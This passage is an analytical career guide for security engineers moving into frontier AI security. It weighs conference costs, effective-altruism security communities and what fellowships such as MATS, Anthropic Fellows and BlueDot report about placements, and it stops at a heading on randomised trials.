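Giving a talk is the most visible way to take part in a conference, and some conferences give newcomers a fairer chance than others. At [un]prompted, reviewers first score proposals without knowing who wrote them. Technical depth and quality of evidence each count for 40%, and a speaker's record is used only to break ties. First-time speakers can ask for a mentor, and every speaker rehearses with committee members. The rehearsal may be valuable in itself, because it gives the speaker about an hour of experienced people's attention.

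Tool demonstrations suit engineers whose best work is code. Black Hat (2026) planned 89 in Arsenal, its programme for open-source projects. The forum's demo fair was far smaller, but a larger share of its visitors probably worked on frontier AI security. A tool that limits how much data can leave a server would probably attract more interest there than among the hundreds of company stands at Black Hat.

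Analysts who discussed the 2026 conferences with Hanselman thought that informal contact between security professionals might be one of the events' greatest benefits. An engineer can use it well with little effort by asking a security lead which problem the team has nobody to work on, then describing similar work of their own. This produces more useful information than asking whether the company is hiring, because the careers page lists openings.

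Small firms are more likely to have unadvertised jobs. A founder with ten employees may create a job for a good engineer they meet at dinner. The founders of Attestable, Asymmetric Security and several other young companies spoke at the 2025 forum. A large AI developer will usually send the same engineer through its normal interviews, but a contact there can still give a referral or explain which of several similar job advertisements fits.

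A workshop on priorities can also help people choose what to work on. AI Security Forum's *Workshops* lists one from 2024 in which Nevo and Lahav asked attendees to help rank the field's gaps. Someone who leaves with a specific unsolved problem and the name of a person who wants it solved has most of what they need for a grant application.

These are ways events could help, but organisers rarely publish whether attendees later changed jobs, and the forum's invitees were often already well connected.

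### What limits an event's usefulness

Attendance at the forum is by invitation, which makes its audience valuable but excludes the people who most need an introduction. An engineer with no contacts can start by presenting at the AI Village or [un]prompted, publish the work, and cite it in a forum application the following year. This takes longer, but the published work would also help with grant and fellowship applications.

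Travel often costs more than the ticket. [un]prompted gives speakers free registration but does not cover travel or hotels. Attendees who cannot afford the $175 practitioner ticket can ask for a free one, according to [un]prompted's *The AI Security Practitioner Conference*, but they still have to pay for the flight. The organisers of the Tel Aviv forum that year also included a question on their website about whether it was safe to come.

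Vendor marketing is heaviest at Black Hat, which had more than 120 sponsored sessions in 2026 and 121 briefings chosen by reviewers. In *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap*, Forrester complains that AI and newly funded marketing crowded out practical risks such as those to critical infrastructure and mobile phones. An engineer can easily spend a day in the exhibition hall talking to salespeople who have no say in hiring engineers.

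Speakers also need their employer's permission. [un]prompted publishes slides and recordings, and its organisers tell speakers to settle any legal objections before submitting a proposal. The talk is due four weeks before the conference. An incident at work may make the best story, but it will take the longest to clear, and a lawyer may remove the details that made it interesting. A demonstration on an open-source system, built at home with the employer's written consent, avoids most of these problems.

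People who don't want their employer to know they are looking for another job can attend events quietly. A published talk on protecting model weights may raise questions if the speaker's job is securing payment systems, so it helps to have an honest answer ready, such as an interest in a growing part of the profession.

### An itinerary for someone already going to DEF CON

Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples, who earns $180,000 a year, already plans to fly to Las Vegas on Thursday evening and stay until Sunday. Assume, for illustration, that the flight costs $350, a hotel room $180 a night and food $70 a day. A badge cost $520 in cash at the door in 2026, according to a copy of DEF CON's news page, *Call for Hosts* (2026). The trip comes to $1,620.

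Adding the AI Security Forum would cost little if it is held on Thursday again, as it was in 2024 and 2025. Adding the AI Summit would cost more than the original trip. The table also includes a separate trip to a three-day [un]prompted, with a $300 flight and a San Francisco hotel at $250 a night.

| Addition | What it pays for | Cash | Extra working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village, Friday to Sunday | Included in the DEF CON badge | $0 | 0 |
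| AI Security Forum, Thursday | One more night, $40 of local travel | $220 | 1 |
| AI Summit, Tuesday, on top of the forum | $2,499 pass, two more nights, food on Wednesday | $2,929 | 2 |
| [un]prompted, as a separate trip | $175 ticket, flight, three nights, food | $1,435 | 3 |

The forum line is based on free entry and on the organisers providing meals, as they did in 2025. Each missed working day costs the engineer about $690 in pay or a day of annual leave. Even with that cost, the forum is the best value for someone who wants to protect frontier models. The AI Summit makes sense only if an employer pays for it, and mainly for someone whose current job is securing that employer's AI.

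The engineer starts preparing about three months ahead. They ask their employer what they may show, apply to the forum as soon as applications open, and register for DEF CON online. Registering in advance guarantees a badge and avoids the queue at the door, where registration opens on Thursday, the day of the forum. The online price may differ from the cash price.

The engineer flies in on Wednesday evening. On Thursday they attend the forum's morning talks, go to one workshop instead of the talks that clash with it, and stay for dinner and the demo fair. A demonstration that works offline and takes less than five minutes is useful. Three good conversations are probably enough for one day, and what each person wanted to know is worth writing down.

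The engineer can spend Friday and Saturday at the AI Village, working from a short list made in advance. Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026) counts 874 sessions at DEF CON in 2025 and estimates that one person could have seen at most a tenth of them, even without sleeping. The engineer might pick four posters close to the work they want to do and talk to the authors, then use the remaining time for the competition or for meeting someone from Thursday again. They can watch the talks that DEF CON records after they get home.

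The village closes at two on Sunday, which leaves the engineer time before the flight to write to the people they met. A message that links to the tool and answers Thursday's question gives the recipient something to respond to. If the forum has turned the engineer down, they can cancel the Wednesday night, spend the $220 on something else, and keep the rest of the plan.

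## Informal security communities around effective altruism

The AI Security Forum grew out of effective altruism, a movement best known for comparing charities. Security matters to many of the movement's members because they worry about global catastrophes, some of which could begin with the theft of a powerful AI model or of instructions for making a dangerous virus.

### The 2019 post on security careers

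In *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Zabel and Muehlhauser argued that security professionals could help reduce global catastrophic risks (GCRs). Both worked at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, but the post was not its official view. They expected states to try to steal advanced AI, and thought a thief might use it carelessly or maliciously. The threat of theft could also lead a developer to skimp on safety checks because it expects to lose its lead. In biology, a researcher who lists the weaknesses in a country's defences so that the government can fix them may also help an attacker who obtains the list.

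The post also drew on Open Philanthropy's failed search, begun in February 2018, for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded. The job matched no standard title and carried little prestige in the profession, and strong candidates could earn six or seven figures a year managing large teams elsewhere. Zabel and Muehlhauser were also cautious about whom to hire, because that person would probably learn where the organisations' systems were weak.

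One commenter had hired security consultants and found it no harder than other hiring. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants, but they had not met its needs. It wanted someone who could work out unusual threats, including targeted attacks by states, and design partly custom defences that staff would tolerate. Open Philanthropy later recommended a $206,464 grant to subsidise security services for non-profits, according to its *Wavefront Security*. Those services would meet some of the same need without a new hire.

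In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand for about 3 to 15 security experts in roles focused on catastrophic risk. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, and might plausibly exceed 75. Chaver has since estimated, in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, that about 120 people have done significant work on securing AI infrastructure against such risks, equivalent to 40 to 60 working full-time. Demand for experts is not strictly comparable to the number of people who have done this work, but the field seems to have grown at least as fast as Zabel and Muehlhauser expected.

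The post asked readers who already cared about catastrophic risk and had a technical background to consider training in security, preferably on a strong team at a company such as Google. It advised them to switch only if they could accept not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years. Readers could fill in a form, which has since closed, and 80,000 Hours might then offer advice or introductions. One commenter pointed out that the form required a Google account, which would deter the privacy-minded people it was meant to attract.

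At least one reader acted on the post by applying for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google. Another commenter later circulated a survey on whether money was keeping people out of the field. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim (2022) then made another appeal to the movement to prioritize security.

### 80,000 Hours' advice, then and now

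In *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (April 2023), 80,000 Hours ranked security among the highest-impact careers it had researched. AI companies had told its staff that security roles were important but hard to fill. 80,000 Hours considered the personal risk small because someone who never found a job at an AI company would still have skills that other employers wanted.

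The career review has since changed its name and audience. The site's menu still listed it as *Information security in high-impact areas* in April 2026. The current version, *AI security*, covers protecting AI from outside attackers, containing AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, and checking that companies and governments obey rules on AI. This last area goes beyond frontier AI security as defined here, since it includes tracking chips and inspecting other countries' training runs.

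The 2019 post recommended that people worried about catastrophe learn security, while 80,000 Hours now advises security professionals to learn about AI and tells experienced ones to apply for jobs immediately. A commenter suggested something similar in 2019, guessing that security was harder to become good at than machine learning. The review reports that the most acute shortages are of people in infrastructure security, hardware and verification, and of people with both deep security experience and a real understanding of machine learning.

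It also describes the drawbacks. Colleagues may have little security experience, managers may give little direction, and whatever a newcomer builds may not get much use. An engineer used to a large security team may mind the isolation more than the unfamiliar technology.

### What exists and how to join

| Channel | How to join | Latest public sign of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Information Security in Effective Altruism, on Facebook | Through Facebook | Still in a directory archived in October 2025 |
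| Group of the same name on the EA Forum | Through the group's page | No upcoming events in December 2025 |
| EA Infosec book club and its Slack channel | Sign-up form | Meetings planned from April 2023 |
| BlueDot Impact's Slack | Invitation, for course participants and facilitators | "Very active", undated |
| 80,000 Hours advising | Application | Open in 2026 |
| Heron careers advice | Contact with Heron's advisers | Recommended by Chaver, undated |

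The public pages for these groups give no membership figures, and the oldest groups appear the least active. The Facebook group dates from December 2019. Friedrich (2025), in *Sharing Our Archived Workplace & Professionals Groups Overview*, still listed it but announced that High Impact Professionals would stop maintaining the directory. The group may still be active, and joining is the easiest way to find out. EA Forum's *Information Security in Effective Altruism* describes a group for members of the movement who want to apply security to catastrophic risk or its other causes.

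The book club described in *EA Infosec* (Clinton, 2023) was more ambitious, with about eleven hour-long meetings planned over 22 weeks on a free book about building secure and reliable systems. Its organizer, Jason Clinton, led a security team at Google at the time and had used the book to retrain software engineers. He wanted people with about three years' experience of real systems, and warned that the club alone would not be enough for a career change. Readers later asked how it had gone and whether there would be a second round, but no answer appears on the page.

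Clinton joined Anthropic as its first head of security in April 2023, the month the meetings were due to start, according to Cohesity's conference biography, *Jason Clinton*. Wim van der Schoot, who had prompted him to organise the club and later ran the first forum, also went to Anthropic. Clinton is listed as an adviser to the AI Security Forum. Someone who joined the book club in 2023 would have met two people who went on to work in security at a frontier developer. It is unclear whether any member got a job through them.

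Much of the activity has probably moved to events and programmes without effective altruism in their names, and Heron is the best example. Chaver recommends Heron's advisers as specialists in security careers. The AI Security Forum listed company founders and academics from Tel Aviv and Ben-Gurion universities among the people at the Tel Aviv forum, which Heron co-ran. An engineer in London or Tel Aviv could ask Heron about local meetings without waiting for the next fellowship.

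BlueDot's Slack is for AI safety in general. A preview copy of the directory *In-person AI safety communities* describes it as very active, but this needs checking. Chat groups for particular events are harder to find. The AI Security Forum's public site links to its X and LinkedIn accounts but advertises no group for attendees, who can ask the organisers whether one exists.

People can use job boards without knowing anyone in the community. 80,000 Hours has a board with a section for AI security, and its staff also give advice calls, where they can help people compare options, meet others in the field and sometimes find a job or funding. The effective altruism opportunities board labels entries by cause, required skills and type of opportunity, so a search for information security brings up fellowships as well as jobs. Its entry for the *Heron AI Security Fellowship* gave a deadline of 27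 December 2025, but Heron accepted applications for another week, so expired entries are worth checking with the organiser.

### What members can learn from each other

A community can offer referrals and candid opinions that a programme is unlikely to publish. 80,000 Hours describes a small field where organisations write papers together and sometimes share offices, so news of good work spreads quickly. It also mentions Slack channels that connect several organisations. No one has published a count of the jobs that come from these contacts.

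In the comments under the 2019 post, one contributor who had run security for a whole start-up valued the experience, but warned that most start-ups don't take security seriously and advised against joining one without strong signs that it did. The same person doubted that junior government jobs offered good mentoring. Others saw more value in government work because a security clearance might give access to classified knowledge about state attackers, and one noted that contractors can get the clearance with better pay.

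Someone considering a job at an AI company could ask the same sort of question today, such as whether the security team can delay a release and whether it ever has. A recruiter is likely to answer more cautiously than a former employee.

Members may also hear early about what funders want. In a post that is not an official Coefficient Giving position, Chaver explains which problems seem to need more people. He estimates that 150 to 200 people work on securing critical infrastructure, and recommends protecting model weights and preparing for rogue copies of a model as higher priorities. He also says Coefficient is interested in funding online and in-person forums for security work, so an engineer who finds the existing groups too quiet could apply for money to start a more active one.

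The people giving advice often know each other. 80,000 Hours thanks both Chaver and Heron's Nitzan Shulman for help with its career review, and Chaver's post refers readers to Heron. An engineer who hears the same recommendation from all three has probably heard one group's opinion, and would benefit from asking someone outside it.

### Do applicants have to share the movement's beliefs?

A strong security engineer who thinks the fear of AI catastrophe is overblown may suspect that funders and organisers would prefer a weaker applicant who agrees with them. Such engineers may be common. One commenter on the 2019 post wrote that many people they knew in security thought effective altruism was wrong about catastrophic risk, though a lot of them had similar worries, such as surveillance that would let a totalitarian state entrench itself.

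The informal groups' published criteria support the suspicion most clearly. The EA Forum's group is for members of the effective altruism movement. The book club was for people who considered themselves "EA-aligned", and it asked about their involvement when they signed up. Among the funders, Coefficient Giving is particularly interested in people who have engaged deeply with catastrophic risk. Of the four past recipients it profiles, one came to AI safety after a BlueDot course and another partly through 80,000 Hours.

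Beliefs seem to matter less where selectors can test skill directly. Heron's listing does not mention views on catastrophe. Anthropic asks for enthusiasm about AI safety in its senior post, but most of the requirements concern engineering. 80,000 Hours lists a focus on catastrophic risks among several things that help, but puts much more weight on security experience. None of these pages explains how reviewers choose between two close candidates, so an unstated preference for certain beliefs could still affect selection.

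Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted people who shared their concern about catastrophic risk, because they might accept less pay and prestige and would probably put more effort into defending against attacks by states. Zabel and Muehlhauser had also struggled to find experienced security staff who could readily adapt to unusual threats. In 2023, 80,000 Hours similarly reported that many organisations wanted to hire people who cared about reducing the risk of catastrophe.

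The argument about pay was stronger in 2019. Clinton wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a comment about why engineers stay at large technology companies, that "FAANG compensation is effective at keeping us from leaving" (Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google). Frontier AI companies now pay very well, and 80,000 Hours says that even non-profits and small firms can match other security salaries. Government jobs still pay less.

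The argument about sensitive roles is only partly convincing. An employee who believes that stolen weights could cause a catastrophe has an extra reason to guard them. But that belief is weak evidence of discretion, and an employer still needs background checks and limits on what any one person can copy. Asking candidates how they would defend against a hostile state makes more sense than asking whether they belong to a movement.

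Selecting on belief may also exclude many experienced people. Jarrah, another commenter on the forum, thought the movement needed ability found mostly in senior people, whereas "EAs tend to be younger and early to mid-career." Jarrah was also sceptical of isolating networks completely, a central part of the plans for RAND's top security level. Specialists in industrial control systems had advised against it, because staff who need to move data will find a way around the isolation, often with an infected USB drive. A group that admits only people who already agree about the danger could easily miss objections like this one.

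Other sceptics question the career advice itself. *We need non-cybersecurity people too*, by someone who mentors effective altruists on IT careers, warns against an oversupply of cybersecurity specialists and argues that general infrastructure experts are also needed. In another forum post, *Information security*, a junior consultant who entered the field hoping to do good concludes that much of the resulting paperwork wasn't worth the effort. The consultant had one year's experience and had worked on five projects, so the post is better evidence about some consulting jobs than about security in general.

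An engineer who disagrees with part of the movement's view can still apply honestly. Coefficient asks for engagement with catastrophic risk, which doesn't require agreement on every scenario. Someone who doubts that an AI would ever escape its developers may still believe that a hostile state should not get a model that can find flaws in power-grid software, and could write a sincere proposal about protecting model weights on that basis.

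## What the programmes report about placements

Several programmes publish figures on what their participants did next. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on AI safety, and BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its course graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. No published figure shows how many people moved from conventional security jobs to frontier AI security jobs, so security professionals can only guess at this from results for all participants.

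| Programme | Participants | Reported outcome | Who is counted | Follow-up | Security professionals shown separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving career grants | Not published | Four careers described | Selected recipients | Varies | No; none of the four came from a security job |
| BlueDot courses | Over 10,000 alumni | 25% in "impactful roles" | Graduates | Six months | No |
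| BlueDot grants | 84 full-time grants, 1,359 small ones | None | | | No |
| Anthropic fellows, first cohort | 10 to 15 | Over 80% wrote papers, over 40% joined Anthropic | The cohort | Not stated | No |
| Anthropic fellows, all cohorts | Over 200 | Over 65% published, over 35% joined Anthropic | All fellows for publications, past cohorts for jobs | Not stated | No |
| MATS, first four programmes | About 157 | 78% in alignment work | 72 people who answered a survey | Months to about two years | No |
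| MATS, graduates before 2025 | Not stated | 80% in AI safety or security | Alumni | Not stated | No; safety and security merged |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | Not stated | 17% without a job | Participants | December 2024 | No |
| Heron fellowship | Not published | None found | | | All participants, by design |
| AI Security Bootcamp | 20 places in London, 10 to 12 in Singapore | None found | | | Singapore was mainly for them |
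| AI Security Forum, Las Vegas 2025 | About 200 | None on the event page | | | No |

### Grant recipients

Of the four people Coefficient Giving profiles, Alexandra Souly has the career closest to AI security. She worked on cloud automation at Microsoft, took a BlueDot course, and used a Coefficient grant to leave her job and study for a master's in machine learning at University College London. During a research internship at Berkeley, she co-wrote a widely used test of jailbreaks. She then joined the UK's AI Security Institute, where she has spent two years testing frontier models and their safeguards.

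Souly was a software engineer and now investigates whether models show signs of aims their developers did not intend, which is more AI safety research than protection of the models. The other three recipients moved further from security. Bryce Cai went from a biology software start-up to SecureBio, which works on biosecurity. Robi Rahman left chemical engineering for data science at Epoch AI, then joined a governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Cecil Abungu moved from constitutional law to AI governance.

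Four successes chosen by the funder are not enough to calculate a success rate. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* records $6,725,013 recommended for such grants from 2022 to 2024, but doesn't report how many people received the money or what they did afterwards. A donor therefore can't work out the average cost of a grant or a placement.

BlueDot's totals count grants paid, regardless of what happened to the recipients. But BlueDot gets regular reports from people on its full-time grants, so it probably knows where many of the 84 ended up. A security engineer would learn more from a list of their old and new job titles than from the total.

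### BlueDot's course graduates

BlueDot's 25% probably counts a wider range of jobs than work on making AI go well, or comes only from certain courses or from the graduates who replied. If it applied to all 10,000 alumni, about 2,500 people would have found impactful roles. That would be a large part of the field, since BlueDot estimates on the same page that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well.

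BlueDot Impact also claims, in its profile on the job site Impactpool, that hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute. The closest available total is the 7,000 people it had trained by then in AI safety, governance and biosecurity. "Hundreds" could mean anywhere from 200 to 999 people, or about 3% to 14% of that total. Some may have worked for these employers before they took the course, and the profile doesn't include what jobs they do.

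*Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a review of 17 programmes, found that only two publish a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a 25% placement rate covers all participants or only those who responded, who may be more likely to have found jobs.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic has changed its claims as the programme has grown.

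| Text | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement for the May and July 2026 cohorts | Over 80% of the first cohort | Over 40% of the first cohort joined |
| Security listing, January 2026 deadline | Over 80% in previous cohorts | Over 40% in previous cohorts received an offer |
| Security listing, September 2026 start | Over 80% in one earlier cohort | 25% to 50% in previous cohorts received an offer |
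| Announcement, October 2026 deadline | Over 65% of fellows published | Over 35% from past cohorts joined |

Anthropic's claim that over 40% of the first cohort joined the company is still available in a copy of its announcement hosted outside its web domain. The closest claim on Anthropic's site is in the security listing with the January deadline, where Anthropic counted offers. Some people turn offers down, so the claims differ, though both could be true.

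According to Rumage, the programme supported 10 to 15 people at launch, so "over 40%" of the first cohort means at least five to seven hires. By October 2026 more than 200 fellows had taken part. Over 35% of them would be more than 70 hires if all had finished, and fewer if some were still in the programme. The percentage has fallen, but the number hired has probably risen about tenfold. For anyone applying now, the better guide is the newer percentage or Anthropic's range of 25% to 50% for offers, which presumably reflects differences between cohorts.

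The figure for papers has also fallen, from 80% to 65%, and Anthropic now applies the 80% to a single cohort. When it launched the programme in 2024, Anthropic wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. Part of the drop may come from a change in what Anthropic counts. "Produced papers" could include unpublished drafts, while "published work" excludes them but includes software such as Petri, a tool for finding misbehaviour in models.

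None of these figures is for the security stream. Even the two security listings give results for the programme as a whole. The programme began with a focus on AI safety research, so most of the fellows counted in the early percentages were probably safety researchers. Anthropic says that some successful fellows had a background in cybersecurity, but not how many. It's unclear whether a fellow who joined the company to secure its servers would count as working "on AI safety".

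### MATS alumni

MATS's best-known figure is that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. *Apply to MATS 9.0*, a call that closed in October 2025, gives this figure only for people who graduated before 2025. It also reports that more than 200 alumni work at organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI, RAND and the AI Security Institute. The next call, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, omits the graduation cutoff and applies "about 80%" to alumni in general, from a total of 446 fellows. The earlier version is safer to rely on because people who graduated in 2025 had had less time to find work.

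About 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, which was advertising for a security researcher. A count of placements would include each founder at most once and leave out the people the new organisation hires.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports the results of a survey of people from the first four MATS programmes, conducted in early to mid-2024. Of roughly 157 alumni, 72 (46%) responded. Of those respondents, 78%, or about 56 people, described their work as alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems behave as intended. The true share among all alumni could range from 36%, if no non-respondents were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were.

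The 78% also includes interns and independent researchers, who may have been living on grants. An engineer who needs a salary would want these groups counted separately. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* also reports that 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, which doesn't mean they were hired.

The same analysis shows that an employer's name isn't enough to classify a job. One of the alumni it lists as working on AI capabilities was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the main stage of training a model. A count of people at frontier AI companies would include that person, although the job is in neither AI safety nor security.

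*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* gives an unusually frank account of what happened to fellows who stayed on for further research after the main programme. By December 2024, 17% still had no job and 22% were studying for a doctorate. Most had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but the retrospective found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. These results may be too pessimistic for 2026, because frontier companies are now much larger and experienced security engineers have skills that many of these researchers lacked. They are still a useful qualification to the 80% figure, since some people working in AI safety did not get the job they wanted.

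MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. An analysis breaks down 106 of them by cohort, but its numbers are hard to believe. Its table puts at least 83% of every cohort at an AI safety organisation, while its summary gives 50% to 80% or more. The table also implies that 81% of respondents were at a frontier AI company, although MATS has placed only a little over 200 of its roughly 450 alumni across all the companies and non-profits it names.

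The results for the newest respondents are especially hard to interpret. The summer 2025 programme held its closing symposium on 22 August, according to MATS (2025), so respondents from that group had barely finished when they replied to the survey. Yet all 15 are listed as working at an AI safety organisation, and 87% at a frontier company. They may have given their mentor's employer as their own. According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the results are an upper bound.

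The survey is more useful on how alumni think MATS helped them. They most often cited research skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21). A security engineer who already has a strong CV may gain most from the contacts and the reference.

MATS doesn't publish separate job outcomes for people from security, and a count of its security track's graduates would be a poor substitute. In summer 2025, the track's projects included Yoav Tzfati's on keeping states from stealing models (described earlier), one on how well AI agents can exploit smart contracts, and one on whether language models can identify AI researchers across different websites. MATS put Naci Cankaya's project in the governance track, although it used confidential computing, a security technique, to check what a data centre is running.

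In a testimonial on the MATS home page, Cankaya, who now works at MIRI, credits the programme with an immeasurable boost to career, network and confidence. This is good evidence that one person valued the programme, but it doesn't show whether the MIRI job involves security. Programmes also have little reason to display testimonials from people who are still looking for work.

### Heron, the bootcamps and the forum

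The programmes designed most closely around security professionals have published the least about their results. A web search on 4 December 2026 found no outcomes or finished projects from the Heron fellowship. The four-month fellowship had probably ended well before then, as the last deadline was 3 January. Some teams may still be writing up their work, and others may have found flaws they cannot yet disclose. Heron pays for milestones, so it should at least know which teams reached them.

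Good Ventures records the grant for the London edition of the AI Security Bootcamp, but not how many people finished or what they did later. Job placements would also be an awkward measure of that edition's success, because it taught security to AI safety researchers and engineers, who might return to the same employer and protect its systems better.

More is known about who attended the Singapore bootcamp. *AI Safety x Cybersecurity Meetup*, the page for an evening event during the course, describes the participants as security professionals from Meta, Microsoft, LinkedIn, IBM and Niantic, and doctoral researchers from Cambridge and Berkeley. The bootcamp therefore reached the people it was designed for. The page doesn't give the number from each group, and attending a week-long course doesn't show that someone went on to work in AI security.

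The effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* has since listed another call for participants, for a seven-day AI Security Bootcamp in Las Vegas for experienced security professionals. The listing appeared under BlueDot's name with a deadline of 21 June 2026, and the board labels the description as AI-written. If BlueDot did run the bootcamp, it could include these participants in its six-month follow-up and report their results separately. Results for a summer 2026 course would be due in early 2027.

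The AI Security Forum's page for its 2025 event in Las Vegas includes no survey of attendees, and the forum's description of its bootcamp gives no results. Wim van der Schoot organised the first forum and later worked in security at Anthropic, but this does not show that the forum led to his job.

### One person in several totals

Adding the programmes' totals together would count some people more than once. Souly took a BlueDot course, received a Coefficient grant and works at the AI Security Institute, so BlueDot and Coefficient could both fairly list her as a success. Winnie Xiao, one of the two fellows behind the smart-contract project at Anthropic, also studied the subject at MATS in summer 2025, so both fellowships could report it if she takes a job in the field.

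Funders therefore have reason to be careful when several organisations they support each report a growing number of placements. Ten successes reported by each of three programmes could be thirty people, or fewer than fifteen if the programmes share alumni. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, an analysis of more than 600 fellowship alumni, leaves the study of people who pass through several fellowships to future work, along with the question of how many alumni are still in AI safety one, two or three years later. A six-month figure would count someone who took a job at a frontier company and returned to banking after a year.

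### Four different outcomes

Programmes use "outcome" for at least four things, which become harder to achieve roughly in this order:

1. **Finishing the programme.** This shows that the workload was manageable and the participant stayed interested. For a one-week bootcamp with free accommodation it shows very little, but for a part-time fellowship alongside a full-time job it's a real achievement.
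2. **Publishing something.** Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have done this. A paper gives an employer something to judge, but its author may be unemployed or still in the job they had before.
3. **Taking any AI safety job.** MATS's 80% is closest to this, although it includes security. The work could be in policy, alignment research or biosecurity.
4. **Taking a frontier AI security job.** No programme publishes a figure for this.

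Suppose a fellowship admits 20 security engineers. Eighteen finish, 12 publish, nine take an AI safety job, and three of those nine take a job protecting frontier models. The organisers could truthfully advertise a success rate of 90%, 60%, 45% or 15%. A security engineer deciding whether to leave a job needs the last figure, though 15% could be a good result if the three were senior people in posts that had been hard to fill.

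For groups this small, counts are more informative than percentages. In a cohort of 10 to 12 people, like Singapore's, one extra placement changes the rate by eight to ten percentage points. It would be clearer to report, for example, that two of eleven participants now protect frontier models, and to give their previous and current job titles and the date the programme checked. Job titles could identify some participants, and security professionals may mind that more than most people, so organisers would need their consent and could ask for it on the application form.

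## Whether the programmes caused the placements

The number of security engineers a programme has placed at frontier AI companies does not show how many of those jobs it caused, because good engineers often change jobs without help. A funder needs to know the number of additional placements, which is the number observed minus the number expected if the programme had not existed. Organisers can count observed placements by contacting former participants, but they can only estimate expected placements, because nobody sees what the same people would have done without the programme.

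None of the programmes described here has published an estimate of its effect on placements. The most useful evidence comes from other job training, where researchers have compared participants with similar people who were left out.

### Why expected placements are hard to estimate

Programmes choose people who are likely to do well. Anthropic screens its fellows much as an employer would, so their employment rate would probably be high even if the fellowship taught them nothing. Comparing them with security engineers in general, or with everyone the fellowship rejected, would therefore be misleading.

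Several programmes can also contribute to the same placement. If an engineer would not have been hired without both a bootcamp and a fellowship, each programme can correctly count the hire as an additional placement, but a funder who paid for both has added only one security engineer.

The benefit of a placement also depends on whom the employer would otherwise have hired. If an AI developer had another candidate who was just as good, the programme changed who got the job but did little for the security of the model weights. The other candidate might take a similar job elsewhere in the field or stay at a bank. The gain is larger when a post has been open for a long time, as with Open Philanthropy's failed search for a security expert in 2018. A funder can't distinguish between these cases by counting additional placements, so it also has to ask employers about them.

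### What an additional placement costs

Suppose a bootcamp has twenty places and costs $223,134, the size of the grant that almost certainly paid for the London bootcamp. The other figures are invented. Eight participants take frontier AI security jobs within a year, and five of them would have done so anyway.

The cost is about $27,900 per placement but $74,400 per additional placement. The second figure depends heavily on how many people would have found jobs anyway:

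| Placed | Would have been placed anyway | Additional placements | Cost per additional placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 6 | $37,200 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | $74,400 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | $223,100 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | No additional placement at any price |

A funder who knows only that eight people found jobs can't tell which row applies, which makes it hard to compare programmes. BlueDot's average Career Transition Grant, about $63,000, looks expensive beside $27,900. The grants would be better value than $74,400 if more than about 85% of them led to an additional placement, which seems a lot to expect.

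The grant amount also excludes what participants give up, such as lost pay. If all twenty were engineers earning $180,000 a year who took four weeks of unpaid leave, including this would raise the cost per additional placement to about $166,400.

On the other hand, a simple count of placements does not measure whether a programme brought people into the field sooner. A programme can also delay people, since someone who spends four months on a full-time fellowship might otherwise have spent them interviewing. For a while, observed placements could even be lower than those expected without the programme.

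### What a cohort of twelve can show

Chance has a large effect on results from small groups. If four of twelve participants find jobs, the placement rate is 33%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 61%. The result is compatible with a programme that usually places anywhere from one person in seven to three in five.

Adding a comparison group of the same size doesn't help much. Suppose four of the twelve attendees find jobs, and so do two of twelve similar people who did not attend. The attendees' placement rate is double, but if the programme had no effect and six of the 24 people were going to find jobs regardless, at least four of those six would be in the programme's group about 32% of the time by chance.

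Studies need larger groups to detect even sizeable effects. In the invented bootcamp, 40% of participants were placed, and 25% would have been placed without the programme. A study would need about 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. If the programme raised the rate from 20% to 50%, about 36 in each group would be enough. No single cohort of the Singapore bootcamp is close to either size, so small programmes would have to combine their results over several rounds or with each other.

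### Engineers who apply directly

Fellows are most naturally compared with equally experienced engineers who apply for the same jobs without a fellowship. Where employers ask only for conventional security experience, many participants could have been hired without a programme.

The job advertisements described earlier suggest that this is often true for senior people. Anthropic's senior post, for example, requires eight years of software engineering but no experience with AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have different requirements. A funder could check in an afternoon whether each of their current security listings requires AI experience, prefers it or doesn't mention it.

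This is a problem for programmes that select on security experience. The Singapore bootcamp asked for at least five years of hands-on work. Its most experienced participants were probably the easiest to place, but also the most likely to have found a job without it. An engineer with five years' experience has less than the eight Anthropic asks for and may have more to gain, provided that some employer will hire at that level.

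Many people may meet the requirements in a job advertisement, though, so a fellowship project or a mentor's referral could decide who gets the post. A fellowship can also serve as a long job interview. Anthropic can watch its fellows work for months before hiring any of them, which may help it hire better people without increasing the number it hires.

Some placements are stronger evidence than others that a programme helped. If an AI developer rejected an engineer, then hired them for a similar job after a fellowship, the fellowship probably contributed, although the extra months of experience or a new vacancy could also explain it. The evidence is weaker for someone who had never applied before the fellowship. Programmes may still make a difference to people who did not know these jobs existed or assumed that they needed a background in AI, but a half-hour conversation might have helped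 them as much as a four-month project and would have cost much less.

### What randomised trials of job training found

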